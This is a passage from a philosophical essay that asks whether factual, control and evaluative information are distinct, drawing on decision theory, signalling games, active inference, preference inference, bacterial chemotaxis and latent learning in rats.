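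I. J. Good, a British statistician, proved in "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) that free information never has a negative value to a rational agent, and that its value is positive if there is any chance that it will change the agent's decision for the better. The agent can ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway, so it can't expect to do worse by receiving it. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second estimate if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. Good answered that the bettor can expect to make better bets with it. Torsell shows that Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw,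 had published a closely related argument in 1931.

Good's theorem relies on assumptions, and Skyrms gives examples of what happens without them. Looking must not change the thing being examined, as it does in a film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it. The agent must also expect to use the information sensibly, unlike a compulsive loser who learns the truth and then picks the worst option. The theorem also fails in Jeffrey's decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what it is a sign of. Someone who follows that theory might refuse a free look into a box because they expect that, after looking, they would make a choice that is a sign of bad news about its contents. *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016) adds another exception for agents whose probabilities are imprecise, and favours decision theories that permit but do not require such agents to avoid free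 evidence.

These exceptions are cases in which learning something might do harm. They don't make facts valuable to an agent that is indifferent to everything, because its utility is constant and it has nothing to gain or lose by learning them.

In the early 1950s, the American statistician David Blackwell worked out when one signal can be ranked above another without knowing what an agent wants. He proved that one signal is at least as valuable as another to every agent, whatever its utilities and prior beliefs, exactly when adding random noise to the first could produce the second. The 80 per cent signal can't be worth more than the perfect one to any agent, because reversing the perfect signal at random one time in five would produce it. But many pairs of signals have no such relation. If a smell shows where the food is and a sound shows where the shelter is, neither is a noisy version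 of the other, and which is more useful depends on how much the monkey wants food and shelter.

The utilities in these calculations don't have to be inside the agent. The small robot whose crossed wires steer it toward light has no utilities, but if it runs on solar power, its owner can calculate what the light sensors are worth. The light changes the robot's path regardless of what the light is worth to anyone. So value-of-information calculations show that facts are useless without some evaluation, but they don't show what a fact needs to have an effect.

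### Adding "do what is best" to the store

If the store of the monkey at the fork contains "Going left is best", it might seem that adding one more item, "Do what is best", would make the monkey go left.

Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) suggests why this doesn't work. The Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

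B. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

The Tortoise refuses to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other, which Carroll labels Z. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, as long as Achilles writes it down as a further premise, C. But it still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles has to add that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The list of premises keeps growing, and the Tortoise never draws the conclusion.

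The usual moral is that inferring something from premises is different from accepting another premise. At some point a thinker has to infer Z from A and B. Likewise, "Do what is best" is one more sentence in the monkey's store, and something has to use it together with "Going left is best" to produce a movement. Adding "If going left is best, and you are to do what is best, then go left" only puts another sentence in the store.

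Storing the instruction "Do what is best" would not produce action either, even though its content is control information. As Cummins pointed out about FIXIT, a rule in memory does nothing until the program passes control to it. A computer's processor fetches and carries out each instruction because of how its circuits work. Adding an instruction to carry out instructions would not help, since the processor could follow it only if it already carried out instructions. So at least some control information must be implicit in the mechanism.

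Simon Blackburn applied Carroll's puzzle to action in "Practical Tortoise Raising" (1995). His Tortoise can agree that one option is better, and even that not choosing it would be unreasonable, yet still not choose it. Blackburn concludes, much as Hume would, that deliberation leads to a choice only if the agent has something that facts and reasoning don't supply.

An anti-Humean can accept most of this. The more natural reading of Carroll's original dialogue is that a rational person who accepts A and B is disposed to accept Z, and that the Tortoise lacks this disposition. Few people take the dialogue to show that drawing a conclusion requires a desire. An anti-Humean can say that a rational person is similarly disposed to do what they judge best. Blackburn would reply that such a disposition already amounts to caring about what is best, so the dispute is again about what counts as a desire.

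The regress applies to desires and utilities too. A table in which food has a utility of 2 and shelter 1 doesn't move the monkey any more than a table of probabilities does. Some mechanism has to multiply the numbers, compare the results and activate the muscles. Carroll's puzzle therefore supports well the claim that facts need control information to produce action, but it doesn't favor Humeans over opponents who believe that the mechanism could act directly on beliefs about what is best.

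### Control and evaluation without facts

A monkey with utilities but no probabilities also has no reason to choose one path over another. It may want food twice as much as shelter, but it doesn't know where either path leads. Control information, however, can produce behaviour without any facts about the surroundings, although the behaviour will often be unsuitable. For example, a garden sprinkler on a timer detects nothing about the garden and comes on at six every morning, even when the ground is already wet.

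In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a much stronger claim in the title of a paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their sense, a regulator responds to changes in a system to keep some outcome steady, and a good one makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. For example, a heating controller might keep a room at 20°C by setting the heater low on mild days, medium on cold days and high on freezing days. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always respond to a given state of the system in the same way. They called this mapping from states to responses a model.

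Conant and Ashby's proof supports much less than their title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the theorem applies only to regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". The mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses can also be constant. If a deep cellar stays at the same temperature as long as its heater is off, the best controller leaves the heater off all year, and the theorem would count this single response as a model of the weather. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, because a controller that reliably froze the room would score as well as one that kept it comfortable. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the idea of a model as a matching structure useful, but finds that the theorem relies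 on premises that are very unlikely to hold in practice.

Virgo and colleagues replace the theorem with one about how an observer can interpret a regulator. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. An observer can treat each internal state of the thermostat as a belief that the room is in one of the conditions that can accompany that state. When the heater is on, the belief might be that the room is between 19°C and 22°C. Virgo and colleagues prove that a device can stay within its limits indefinitely, from at least some starting point, if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently with what it senses and always imply that it is meeting its goal.

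The theorem covers every good regulator, but the beliefs an observer attributes to a regulator may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs would change with each clue. The observer also chooses what counts as the goal. The theorem therefore shows that people can always describe successful regulation in terms of beliefs, not that every regulator uses factual information.

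### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result. If an agent is competent enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query its choices can work out approximately how its environment behaves. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates of how likely each action in a given situation is to lead to each possible next situation.

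Their proof uses a series of bets. Suppose a monkey's jump between two branches succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the monkey can pursue any goal we give it. We ask it to make ten jumps and to choose one of two goals, succeeding at most r times or more than r times. When r is 6, the second goal is the better bet, with about a 0.65 probability of being achieved, and when r is 7, the first is better, with a probability of about 0.62. So an ideal agent switches from the second goal to the first when r reaches 7, and an observer who sees the switch can infer that the jump succeeds roughly 70 per cent of the time. More jumps give a more precise estimate. The observer can repeat the procedure for every action in every situation.

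A real agent will make mistakes. Richens and colleagues assume only that, for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If p is the true probability that an action has a certain result and p̂ is the observer's estimate, the error is at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a result has a probability of 0.5 and an ideal agent can handle goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the true probability. If the agent succeeds half as often as it could, the estimate is within 0.1. The bound is weak for rare events, though. For a result with a probability of 0.001, the error could be more than four times that probability even for the ideal agent, so an agent can be competent at these goals without knowing much about unlikely dangers.

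The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many situations, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible events such as a fatal fall. In the original version, the agent's choices can't be random. Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

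Competence at one-step goals doesn't require a world model. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal it must reach with its next action, its choices put no useful limits on any of the probabilities. To find food at the fork, the monkey needs to go left, but it doesn't need to know that the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. It would make the same choice if they were 0.2 and 0.1.

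The monkey's choice still depends on a fact, that food is more likely on the left. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much information of this kind a policy contains when it maximises a single reward. They assume that an observer starts out knowing nothing about the environment and treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. If there are n situations with m actions available in each, learning which policy is best gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits. With ten situations and two actions, that is 10 bits, one for each correct choice. The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every situation. If the reward is constant, every policy is equally good, so facts about the environment don't help the agent choose, and learning that a policy is optimal gives the observer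 no information about the environment.

Later work extends the theorem. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, allows for random choices and requires the agent to do well only on average. Suppose an agent must choose between bets with success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If its overall chance of success is within 3 per cent of the best possible, it must choose the worse bet no more than 4 per cent of the time, so its choices have to reflect the difference between them. Nayebi also shows that agents that can't see everything relevant need something like a memory of what has happened. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers a similar case, in which the agent observes only its own history, so any information it has about which world it is in must be implicit in its memory. But Nayebi stresses that an agent has to make only the distinctions its tasks test. A monkey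 that never needs to tell two kinds of bark apart may treat them as the same.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that the theorem still holds for agents that observe little or nothing of their surroundings, as long as their goals refer to what is really there. In the proof, the best agent makes one informed choice between two bets and then moves at random until it has finished. It might achieve its goal without detecting that it has. If its goals referred only to what it could observe, it might not need to know the hidden facts.

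For agents with many long-term goals, there is a strong case that factual information is necessary for success. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem establishes only that the agent's policy encodes this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem without containing a separate description of the world. Recovering the facts from such a table would also require knowing the goals. An observer who sees a competent monkey go left at the fork can infer that food is more likely there only if they know the monkey wants food. If they know it wants shelter, they can infer from the same choice that shelter is more likely there.

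## Whether the three kinds can be separated, and whether they are all there are

In a thermostat, the factual information is in the metal strip and the target is on the dial, so the two are easy to tell apart. They are harder to separate in many animal signals.

### Signals that inform and direct at once

When a hen finds food, she makes a particular call and her chicks run to her. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the call describes and directs at the same time.

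Ruth Millikan derives the content of a hen's food call from its function, which is roughly the effect of past calls that explains why hens still make them. The calls bring chicks to food, so they have the directive content "come here and eat". They are beneficial only if there is food where the hen is, so they also have the descriptive content "there is food here now". Either content can fail without the other, since a chick might come and find no food, or stay where it is when there is food.

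Millikan denies that the hen's food call simply joins a fact to an instruction, as a note on a kitchen table might. The call leads the chick straight to running, and the hen's position determines where it runs. The chick presumably doesn't first form a belief about food, retrieve a desire to eat and conclude that it should go. Combining a pure description with a pure goal takes practical inference, which is a more advanced ability. Millikan therefore expects representations that both describe and direct to have evolved first, and beliefs and desires to have developed from them by specialisation.

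The hen's food call in Millikan's example carries control information as well as a fact, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that facts alone do not produce action. Millikan herself holds that representations of facts have no ultimate use unless they combine with representations of goals. Her example does count against assuming that factual and control information are always carried by different states, since one state can carry both. A besire, a state that is both a belief and a desire, would also do this, but a chick can respond to the call without any thought about what it ought to do.

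Whether chicks respond as directly as Millikan supposes is an empirical question. If a well-fed chick ignored the call but went to the spot an hour later when it was hungry, it would have used the information about food without obeying the direction, so something in the chick would have separated the two.

Human intentions may be pushmi-pullyu representations too. A woman who intends to be in Leeds on Friday buys a ticket, and she also turns down a dinner at home that evening because she expects to be away. Millikan suggests that the brain uses one representation for both purposes, since a duplicate would waste space. The intention's descriptive and directive contents are the same, unlike those of the hen's call.

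Words such as "rude" seem both to describe behaviour and to encourage an attitude to it. Millikan doubts that the notions "descriptive" and "directive" are enough to explain what that attitude is. This is some reason to treat evaluative information as a third kind.

Philosophers disagree about how many states are both descriptive and directive. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Marc Artiga argues that theories like Millikan's, which explain content by biological function, must treat all representations as pushmi-pullyu if they treat simple ones that way. The hen's call could not then be more primitive than purely descriptive or directive states, because there would be none. Ward (2026) sets a stricter standard for directive representations, requiring them to make a specific contribution to bringing about an outcome that is separable from any particular behaviour. By this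 standard, a call that only set off running would not be directive, but one that helped chicks reach the food by whatever movements the ground required might be.

### When a signal's two meanings come apart

David Lewis had described a similar ambiguity in *Convention* (1969). His model has a sender, who sees the state of the world but can only send signals, and a receiver, who can act but sees only the signals. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020), treat it as a minimal model of communication in general. In Lewis's example, the lantern code of the American Revolution, the sexton of a Boston church was to hang one lantern if the British came by land and two if they came by sea, so that Paul Revere could prepare the right defence.

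The smallest useful version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts. Both players score 1 if the receiver does act 1 in state 1 or act 2 in state 2, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sender uses signal A in state 1 and B in state 2, and the receiver responds to A with act 1 and to B with act 2. They score 1 every time, and neither could do better by changing alone. If the sender always used A, the signal would carry no information and the receiver could average only a half.

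In the successful arrangement, signal A is sent exactly when the world is in state 1, and the receiver does act 1 exactly when A is sent. A therefore carries one bit about the state and one bit about the act, and nothing in the game makes "it is state 1" a better translation than "do act 1". *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (Franke 2012) describes such meanings as hybrids of assertion and directive. The scores are the evaluative part of the game, but neither player needs to represent them, because natural selection or trial and error can produce the same arrangement.

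Lewis suggested that whether a signal is indicative or imperative depends on who has to deliberate. Huttegger's *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* (2007) built this into the signalling game. In state 1, the sender should deliberate and the receiver should act at once, and Huttegger calls the signal for this state imperative. In state 2, the sender should send a signal without deliberating and the receiver should work out what to do, and he calls this signal indicative. The players score 1 only if they get both the act and the deliberation right. In his simulations of evolving populations, every run ended in one of the two arrangements that score 1 in both states.

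California ground squirrels seem to have one alarm call for hawks and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the hawk call for a ground predator that is already close, and the ground call for a distant hawk. Huttegger suggests that the calls differ in urgency. When a predator is close, a listener that stops to think may die, so the call works as an order to hide. When the predator is far away, the listener has time to decide what to do.

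The meanings separate less sharply when the players lose fewer points for coordinating poorly. In a second version of the game, the players still get half a point in some cases where the wrong one deliberates. About 80 per cent of runs reached one of the two best arrangements, and the rest reached one of four others in which one player always deliberates and the other never does. If who deliberates makes no difference to the score, the distinction disappears and the game reduces to Lewis's.

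In *Separating Directives and Assertions Using Simple Signaling Games* (2011), Kevin Zollman objected that Huttegger's signals still carry full information about both the state and the act. He proposed that an indicative should carry full information about the state but not the act, and an imperative the reverse. His game has one sender and two receivers who need to do different things.

For example, suppose a lookout is helping two hunters, Ann on the north side of a valley and Ben on the south. The hunter on the same side as the deer should drive it while the other waits in ambush. The lookout could call "north" or "south" to both. Either call specifies where the deer is, but "north" leads Ann to drive and Ben to wait, so across the two hunters it carries no information about the act. Or the lookout could call "drive" to one and "wait" to the other. "Drive" specifies what the hearer will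 do but does not, by itself, specify where the deer is.

Zollman's condition works only if one averages over the receivers. Ann hears "drive" only when the deer is in the north, so if she knows the arrangement, she can still work out from each call both where the deer is and what to do. The difference between indicative and imperative signals lies in how the whole group uses them.

Neither game lets a fact and an order share their content, as "The door is closed" and "Close the door" do. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, designed a game that does. Each message has a main part, which reports something the sender can see, and a marker, which shows whether the main part is enough to determine the right act or the receiver must also consult something only the receiver can see. Simulated players learned to use messages this way, but only about a third of the perfect arrangements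 they reached were of this kind. Chen treats the marker for "this is enough" as imperative, but accepts that one could instead read both markers as reporting a further fact about the world.

Chen's game shows that the instruction "do act 1" can always be restated as a fact, "this is a situation in which act 1 is right". But some signals do not correspond to any outside state. Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out that signals can coordinate one agent's act with another's, as when two friends prefer different outings but would rather go together than separately. If one sends the message "football", the signal expresses the sender's intention and directs the other's choice.

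### Beliefs and values that choices can't distinguish

An observer cannot work out both what an agent believes and what it wants just by watching its choices, however many there are.

Suppose two monkeys, Mo and Kit, each have to choose between a fig tree and a cave without knowing whether it will rain. Mo thinks rain has a probability of 1/5. The tree is worth 0 to Mo in the rain and 5 in dry weather, and the cave is worth 10 in the rain and 2 in dry weather. Kit's utilities are the same as Mo's in dry weather and k = 4 times as large in the rain. To find Kit's probabilities, we divide Mo's probability of rain by 4, which gives 0.05 for rain and leaves 0.8 for dry weather. We then divide both by their sum, 0.85, so that they add up to 1. Kit's probability of rain is therefore 1/17.

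| | Probability of rain | Tree: rain, dry | Cave: rain, dry | EU(tree) | EU(cave) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo | 1/5 | 0, 5 | 10, 2 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| Kit | 1/17 | 0, 5 | 40, 2 | 4.71 | 4.24 |

Both go to the tree, and they would agree about any other pair of actions too. In general, if each state s has its own positive multiplier k(s), the new expected utility of every action a is

EU′(a) = EU(a) / Z, where Z = Σ p(s) / k(s)

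Dividing every expected utility by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

New evidence doesn't distinguish Mo from Kit either. If dark clouds are twice as likely before rain as before dry weather, seeing them raises Mo's probability of rain to 1/3 and Kit's to 1/9. The cave is then worth 4.67 to Mo and the tree 3.33, while the cave is worth 6.22 to Kit and the tree 4.44, so both switch from the tree to the cave.

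The American statistician Leonard Savage, who showed how to derive probabilities from choices, avoided this problem by assuming that an outcome's utility doesn't depend on which state occurs. Suppose ten figs are worth ten times as much as one, whatever the weather, and each monkey must choose between getting ten figs if it rains and getting one fig if it stays dry. Mo should choose the ten figs and Kit the single fig. But if figs are worth four times as much to Kit in the rain, Kit will choose the ten figs too. Savage's assumption is often sensible, but we can't tell from the choices alone when it holds.

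Mo and Kit are at least rational. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows what an agent would do in every situation but not how rational it is. They divide the agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which includes all its biases and limitations and turns any reward function into a policy. They prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

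A monkey that always goes for figs might want figs and plan well. It might also hate figs and plan so badly that it always does the worst thing by its own standards. Or it might want nothing and have a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

Scientists usually reject strange hypotheses like these because simpler ones fit the data. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. By this measure, the strange accounts are very simple. The account of the monkey that wants nothing needs only its policy and a reward of zero. The account of the fig-hater is the sensible account with two signs reversed, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short.

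Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a human being would be more complex than the strange ones, because it would have to specify many biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument is a conjecture, and they prove only that simplicity does not rule out the strange accounts.

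The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, since a helper who accepted the fig-hating account would take the figs away. People do work out what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to Hume's remarks on deriving "ought" from "is". That thesis is different from his claim about motivation, and inferring what someone wants differs from inferring what anyone ought to do.

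Neither result shows that the agent itself has no division between facts and values. Both concern what an outsider can learn from behaviour.

### Desires as predictions

Some theories of the mind use a single kind of quantity for both beliefs and desires. The best known is active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed. On this theory, an animal acts to make its predictions come true. When a person reaches for a cup, the brain predicts the feeling of an outstretched arm, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is correct. Meanwhile, the brain gives less weight to evidence that the arm hasn't moved yet.

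For choices between courses of action, active inference uses a quantity called expected free energy, which the agent tries to keep low. In plain terms, it is how surprising the results of an action would be to an agent that expects to get what it prefers, minus how much the agent would learn:

G(a) = E[−log₂ p*(o)] − expected information gain

Here o is an outcome of action a, and p*(o) is the probability that the agent's preferences give it.

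Suppose a monkey's preferences give "fed" a probability of 0.9 and "hungry" a probability of 0.1. The surprise is then 0.15 bits for being fed and 3.32 bits for going hungry. If the path on the left leads to food 80 per cent of the time, and the path on the right 30 per cent, then with nothing to learn on either path

G(left) = 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 3.32 ≈ 0.79

G(right) = 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 3.32 ≈ 2.37

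The monkey goes left. But if going right would also show it which of four equally likely valleys has water, it would gain 2 bits of information. G(right) would fall to 0.37, and the monkey would go right to explore.

The theory keeps the difference in direction of fit between belief and desire, although some supporters take it to do away with desire. A 2012 paper by Friston, Spyridon Samothrakis and Read Montague, for example, has the subtitle "optimal control without cost functions". The monkey has two probabilities of being fed on the left. The first, 0.8, is like a belief. It is how often the path leads to food, and it should change if the food moves. The second, 0.9, is like a desire, because it stays the same however often the monkey goes hungry. If it fell to match experience, a starving monkey would come to expect hunger and stop looking for food.

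If the information term is left out of G, minimising G is the same as maximising expected utility, where the utility of each outcome is log₂ p*(o). Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer make a similar point in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022). They distinguish models of movement, which need not include desires, from models of decisions, which contain terms for what an agent desires and how strongly.

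The philosopher Colin Klein is more critical in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018). An animal that only wanted to avoid surprise could stay in a dark, quiet room until it starved. Supporters of predictive coding usually reply that animals expect to be fed, so starving would surprise them. Klein thinks the problem is serious and that the proposed solutions are either empirically inadequate or impossible to compute. Expecting food would keep the animal out of the dark room, but only because the expectation acts as a goal.

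In models of decisions, then, active inference mostly keeps desire under another name. It also makes substantive claims, for instance that curiosity and preference trade off in the same units and that the brain controls movement by predicting sensations. If these claims are right, control and factual information share a format in the brain but still have different roles.

### When goals decide what counts as a state

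Active inference turns preferences into a kind of prediction. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes instead that an agent's goals determine how it describes the world. In standard reinforcement learning, a designer lists the possible states and then attaches rewards to them. Animals have no designer to do this. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, whereas someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which cars are taxis and whether they are free.

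In the theory of Nadav Amir and his colleagues, a goal is an order of preference among patterns of experience. Patterns that are equally good for the goal belong to the same "telic state", from the Greek word for an end or purpose. Suppose there are six routes from your home to the park. If you care only about getting there, all six belong to one telic state. If you also want coffee, they divide into those that pass your favourite café and those that don't. Amir and his colleagues trace the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who thought that people group different objects together as cups because they can all be used for drinking.

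Telic states can reduce how much an agent has to keep track of. If a rat must visit ten places in a fixed order to get food, a description that records separately whether it has visited each place has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A rat that knows the order needs to remember only how far it has got, which takes 11 states. Amir and colleagues predict that agents using telic states will learn such tasks faster, but they assume that the rat already has a detailed representation of its goal, and acquiring one may be the hardest part of the task.

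On the telic-state account, a telic state combines the descriptive and evaluative parts of a world model. Goals do affect which facts an agent represents, as Vakarelov also held. But which streets go past the café doesn't depend on whether anyone wants coffee, and a person who wants coffee and wrongly thinks that Mill Lane passes the café will end up at the park instead. The account itself assumes that the agent uses a fixed model of its environment to predict what each policy will lead to, so it still includes factual information that the goal does not determine.

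A stronger version of the theory would have no such model, only categories that the agent builds for each goal. This would really merge the kinds, but an agent that sorted routes only by whether they led to coffee would have to start again when it wanted a chemist. Amir and colleagues predict that brain areas researchers associate with either states or values will turn out to encode both together. Testing this could provide evidence for or against merging, although they call their predictions about the brain speculative.

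### Suppositions and plans nobody has adopted

A woman at the edge of a frozen lake might suppose that the ice is thin to work out what would happen if she walked on it. Her supposition doesn't seem to be factual information, because she has made no mistake if the ice turns out to be thick. It isn't a goal, because she isn't trying to make the ice thin, and it doesn't rank anything. If she considers and rejects a plan to walk round the lake, that plan is also hard to classify, because it specifies what to do but nothing in her is set to carry it out.

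One could add a fourth kind for such cases, but an agent can entertain all three kinds of content without adopting them.

| Kind of content | Adopted | Only entertained |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | She believes the ice is thick | She supposes the ice is thin |
| Control | She intends to cross | She considers walking round |
| Evaluative | She prefers staying dry | She imagines the tastes of a winter swimmer |

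Information therefore seems to have a status as well as a kind. The kind depends on what would count as success if the agent adopted the content. If she came to believe that the ice was thin, she could be wrong, and if she adopted the plan to walk round, she could fail to carry it out. Sloman's encapsulated information about other minds has a similar status.

Suppositions also help to produce ordinary factual information. By supposing that the ice is thin, the woman may conclude that if it is thin, it will crack near the middle. That conclusion can be wrong even if the ice is thick. Similarly, Millikan holds that representing a possible action would serve no purpose unless people sometimes carried out such actions. So on her view, a possible path across a room is directive content even when nobody takes it.

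There is some evidence that the brain handles status separately from content. Millikan cites the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, who found evidence that imagining a movement and performing it involve some of the same brain area. Jeannerod suggested that a person can imagine a movement without making it because the brain inhibits the normal connections to the motor pathways. If so, an imagined movement has the same content as an intended one, and control information elsewhere determines whether the person makes the movement.

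Questions work as control information, because an agent that takes up a question has the goal of finding out the answer. So they are not another exception, even though a question like "Is the ice thick?" is neither true nor false.

### Opening up the agent

If Mo and Kit were robots, an engineer who could look inside them might settle what an outside observer can't. Suppose Mo's program stores a probability of 1/5 for rain in one part of its memory and its utilities in another. If the probability changes when clouds appear, and the program uses it for every decision that depends on the weather, the probability is factual information. If changing the utilities alters what Mo pursues but not what it forecasts, the utilities are evaluative information. The names of the variables don't matter for this test, because a programmer can choose any name.

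Inspection could also show that an agent has no such division. A third robot might store only the products of Mo's probabilities and utilities, which are 2 for the cave in the rain, 1.6 for the cave in dry weather, 0 for the tree in the rain and 4 for the tree in dry weather. It adds them up for each action, getting 3.6 for the cave and 4 for the tree, and goes to the tree. When it sees dark clouds, it doubles the products for rain. The total for the cave rises to 5.6, and the robot switches to the cave, just as Mo does. Nothing in this robot represents how likely rain is or how good the cave would be. This is a disadvantage when the robot gets a new task, such as drying nuts in the sun, because it needs new products, whereas Mo can apply its probability of rain at once.

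The same approach deals with the monkey that hates figs and always does the worst thing by its own standards. A robot version would store a large negative number for figs and choose the action with the lowest number. Engineers build many controllers this way and call the number a cost. Minimising a cost and maximising a reward are the same mechanism with the signs reversed, so the robot has no hidden hatred of figs.

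An active inference program normally stores the probabilities that encode the agent's preferences in a separate table from those that describe how the world works. Someone can therefore change what the agent seeks without changing what it forecasts. This is good evidence that evaluative and factual information are separate in the program, even though both tables contain probabilities.

The three kinds of information are much harder to separate in animals than in machines, because one group of cells may do several jobs and damaging it can change all of them. Experimenters can sometimes change only one kind. For example, they can make a familiar food unpleasant and then test whether an animal still works for it. But if the signal from a hen's food call goes straight from a chick's ears to its legs, no operation on the chick could remove the information that there is food and leave the instruction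 to come.

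## Evidence from bacteria, animals and people

### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has no nerves, and biologists know nearly every part of the mechanism that guides it toward food. The cell swims by rotating several filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they bundle together and push the cell forward in a "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates, and the cell tumbles and sets off in a new direction. A run lasts about a second and a tumble about a tenth of a second, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*.

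The cell can't choose which way to face after a tumble, but it runs for longer when the concentration of food is rising. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.4 seconds toward sugar and 1 second away from it. One run each way, plus two tumbles of 0.1 seconds each, takes 2.6 seconds and leaves the cell 8 micrometres closer, so it drifts toward the sugar at about 3 micrometres a second.

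*Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* describes the pathway from detection to movement. Receptors in the cell's membrane bind attractants, which are mostly nutrients, and repellents. The receptors control an enzyme, CheA, which passes a phosphate group to a small protein, CheY. CheY then drifts to the motors that turn the flagella and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which causes the cell to tumble. Attractants make CheA less active, so the cell tumbles less, and repellents have the opposite effect.

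To detect a rising concentration, the cell has to compare the present with the past few seconds. It does this through methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to the receptors. As *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains, one enzyme adds these groups mainly to inactive receptors, which makes them more active, and another removes them mainly from active ones. If the sugar rises and stays high, the receptors become less active, then gradually return to their middle level. Methylation lags behind the concentration, so it carries information about the concentration a moment ago.

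The state of the receptors is factual information, and the effect of CheY on the motors is control information. Evaluative information is harder to find, but a rise in attractant prolongs the run, which is enough for a minimal positive affect as Sloman, Chrisley and Scheutz define it. Attractants and repellents also act on the same enzyme, so they can offset each other. When Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed bacteria to both at once in 1974, their direction depended on which stimulus was stronger. So the chemistry contains an implicit ranking of some surroundings above others.

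But this ranking is mostly built in, and the cell doesn't work it out from what the chemicals do for it. Adler reported in 1969 that mutant bacteria that can't use the sugar galactose still swim toward it. One of the five receptors, Aer, is closer to a need sensor, however, because it responds to the cell's own energy metabolism. Selection can alter the mechanism over many generations. In *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* (2025), for example, bacteria that lacked some of the usual components evolved to recover part of their ability to navigate.

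Chemotaxis, the behaviour by which bacteria swim towards chemicals such as sugar, supports the claim that facts need control information to produce action. Without the gene for CheY, a cell's receptors can still bind sugar, but the cell swims without tumbling to change direction and no longer finds its way to the source. Chemotaxis doesn't show that facts need a desire, because the cell has no goal it could keep while trying another method.

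### Rats in a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought that a rat's learning also consisted of links from detection to movement, formed by experience. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, their favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing responses. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought instead that rats learned how a maze was laid out and what led to what.

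In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen T-shaped junctions, each with one blind alley. They counted each entry into a blind alley as an error. One group found food at the end from the first day and steadily improved. A second group never found any and improved only a little. A third group first found food on the eleventh day. This group's errors fell sharply on the next run, and it soon did at least as well as the rats that had always found food. According to *Tell me why*, a review of research on memory, it became faster than those rats.

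The third group could hardly have learned the whole maze from one meal, so they must have learned much of it during the ten days without food in the maze, when their behaviour gave little sign of it. Tolman called this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) notes that the result cast doubt on Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which makes reward essential to learning.

A model known as the successor representation shows how facts could wait for a value in this way. For each place s, the learner stores M(s, s′), the number of visits it expects to make to each other place s′, with later visits counting for less. The value of being at s is then

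V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′)

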